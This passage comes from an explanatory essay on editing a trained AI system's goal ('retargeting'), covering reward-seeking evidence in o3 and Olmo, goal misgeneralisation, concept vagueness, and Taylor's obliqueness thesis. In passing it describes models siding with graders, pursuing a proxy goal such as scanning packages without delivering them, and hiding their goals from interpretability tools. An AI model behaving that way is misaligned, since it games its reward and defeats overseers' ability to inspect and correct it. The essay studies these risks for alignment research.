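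The evidence so far is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with the grader more in later stages of its training than in earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and did not replicate the effect. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in amount or variety, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward.

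A trained system can also develop other goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents' goals generalise. Researchers who want to replace a system's outermost goal therefore can't assume that this goal is either reward or the one its developers intended.

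### Describing the new goal

Even if a search accepts any goal, researchers still have to describe the goal they want. Wentworth expected this to be more like writing the goal in the system's own conceptual language than picking a concept from a list. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

*Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that describing a target takes less effort the closer the system's concepts are to human ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis says, roughly, that different intelligent systems tend to arrive at the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. For example, if a system has a million concepts, picking one takes about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. If no single concept matches the target and researchers have to build it from fifty, they need about 1,000 bits to pick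 the fifty, plus more to specify how they fit together.

A concept can also be too vague to serve as a goal, because a system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Suppose that in training, every package that arrives at A is also scanned there. The system could then use a single concept for "package at A" and "package scanned at A". If researchers make this concept the goal, the system may behave well until it discovers a way to scan packages without delivering them. This could happen even if the edit pointed the search at the intended concept.

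DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> has a stricter limit, since its input can describe any set of stickers but not a rule about which faces to turn. Researchers know they can't express such a rule as a goal, whereas a vague concept may pass every test they think of. Wentworth considered this a bigger problem for very capable systems, because a slightly wrong target could have disastrous results, and preferred targets that would fail gracefully.

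A system could also protect its goal by making it hard to find. Some supporters of the proposal suggest running interpretability tools from the beginning of training, so that researchers can identify the goal before the system can hide it. Researchers would also have to check that no important part of the system's planning bypasses the search they found. The maze network shows why, because it still responded to the real cheese after researchers had edited all eleven channels known to mark it.

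### Orthogonality and obliqueness

Retargeting also assumes that a system's goal is separate enough from the rest of it to replace. The well-known claim in Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* seems to support this. In its weak form, the claim is that an agent can have any goal, however intelligent it is. A stronger version adds that building such an agent is no harder than the goal itself makes it. For example, people offered a fortune for paperclips would have no special difficulty working out how to make them.

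Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged the strong form in 2024. Taylor reads it as a claim about the length of programs:

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{constant},$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Domain-independent planners fit this formula well, because the same code works for every goal and a new goal adds only a line of PDDL. A planner with a large pattern database fits it too, since a short program can compute the whole database from the task and the goal. But program length does not include the time that this computation takes. Strong orthogonality in Taylor's sense can therefore hold for a planner even if changing its goal means starting again.

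Taylor's alternative, the obliqueness thesis, is that an agent's values are neither independent of its intelligence nor bound to converge on one outcome as its intelligence increases. On this view, agents generally don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thinking and values that stay fixed. One of Taylor's arguments is that the same behaviour can result from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose that a driver has to take a package to A or B without knowing where the customer is:

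| | Probability: customer at A | Probability: customer at B | Value of a correct delivery to A | Value of a correct delivery to B | Expected value of going to A | Expected value of going to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Driver 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Both drivers go to A, and they would agree on any other choice where the same change of beliefs and values applied. Suppose researchers replace both drivers' values with 4 for a correct delivery to A and 3 for a correct delivery to B. Driver 1 still goes to A, because the expected value is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. Driver 2 goes to B, because the expected value is 2 for B and 1.33 for A. The same edit has different effects on systems that behaved identically before it, so researchers need to know both a system's beliefs and its values before editing either. Taylor considers this argument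 weaker than some of the others. Evidence about where customers really are would also eventually correct the beliefs of at least one driver.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is more serious for retargeting. People describe goals in terms of what they think exists, and more intelligent agents tend to revise those terms. If a system learns that "A" is really two warehouses under different management, "package at A" becomes ambiguous, and the system has to decide what to do with its old goal. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a goal into new concepts. Wentworth hoped that a sufficiently competent system would handle such changes well, but acknowledged that the target might otherwise lose its meaning.

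In planners, the goal mostly influences the concepts, rather than the other way around. Cartesian abstraction, for example, makes only the distinctions that its goal requires. A planner's goal can therefore shape its description of the world, even if the goal never changes.

Taylor argues informally for the obliqueness thesis and does not claim to prove it. Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only about three degrees, which would make them almost completely dependent on each other, but admits that it is unclear what this number would measure. The argument gives reasons to expect a retargeted goal to drift as a system learns, but includes no estimate of how fast or how far.
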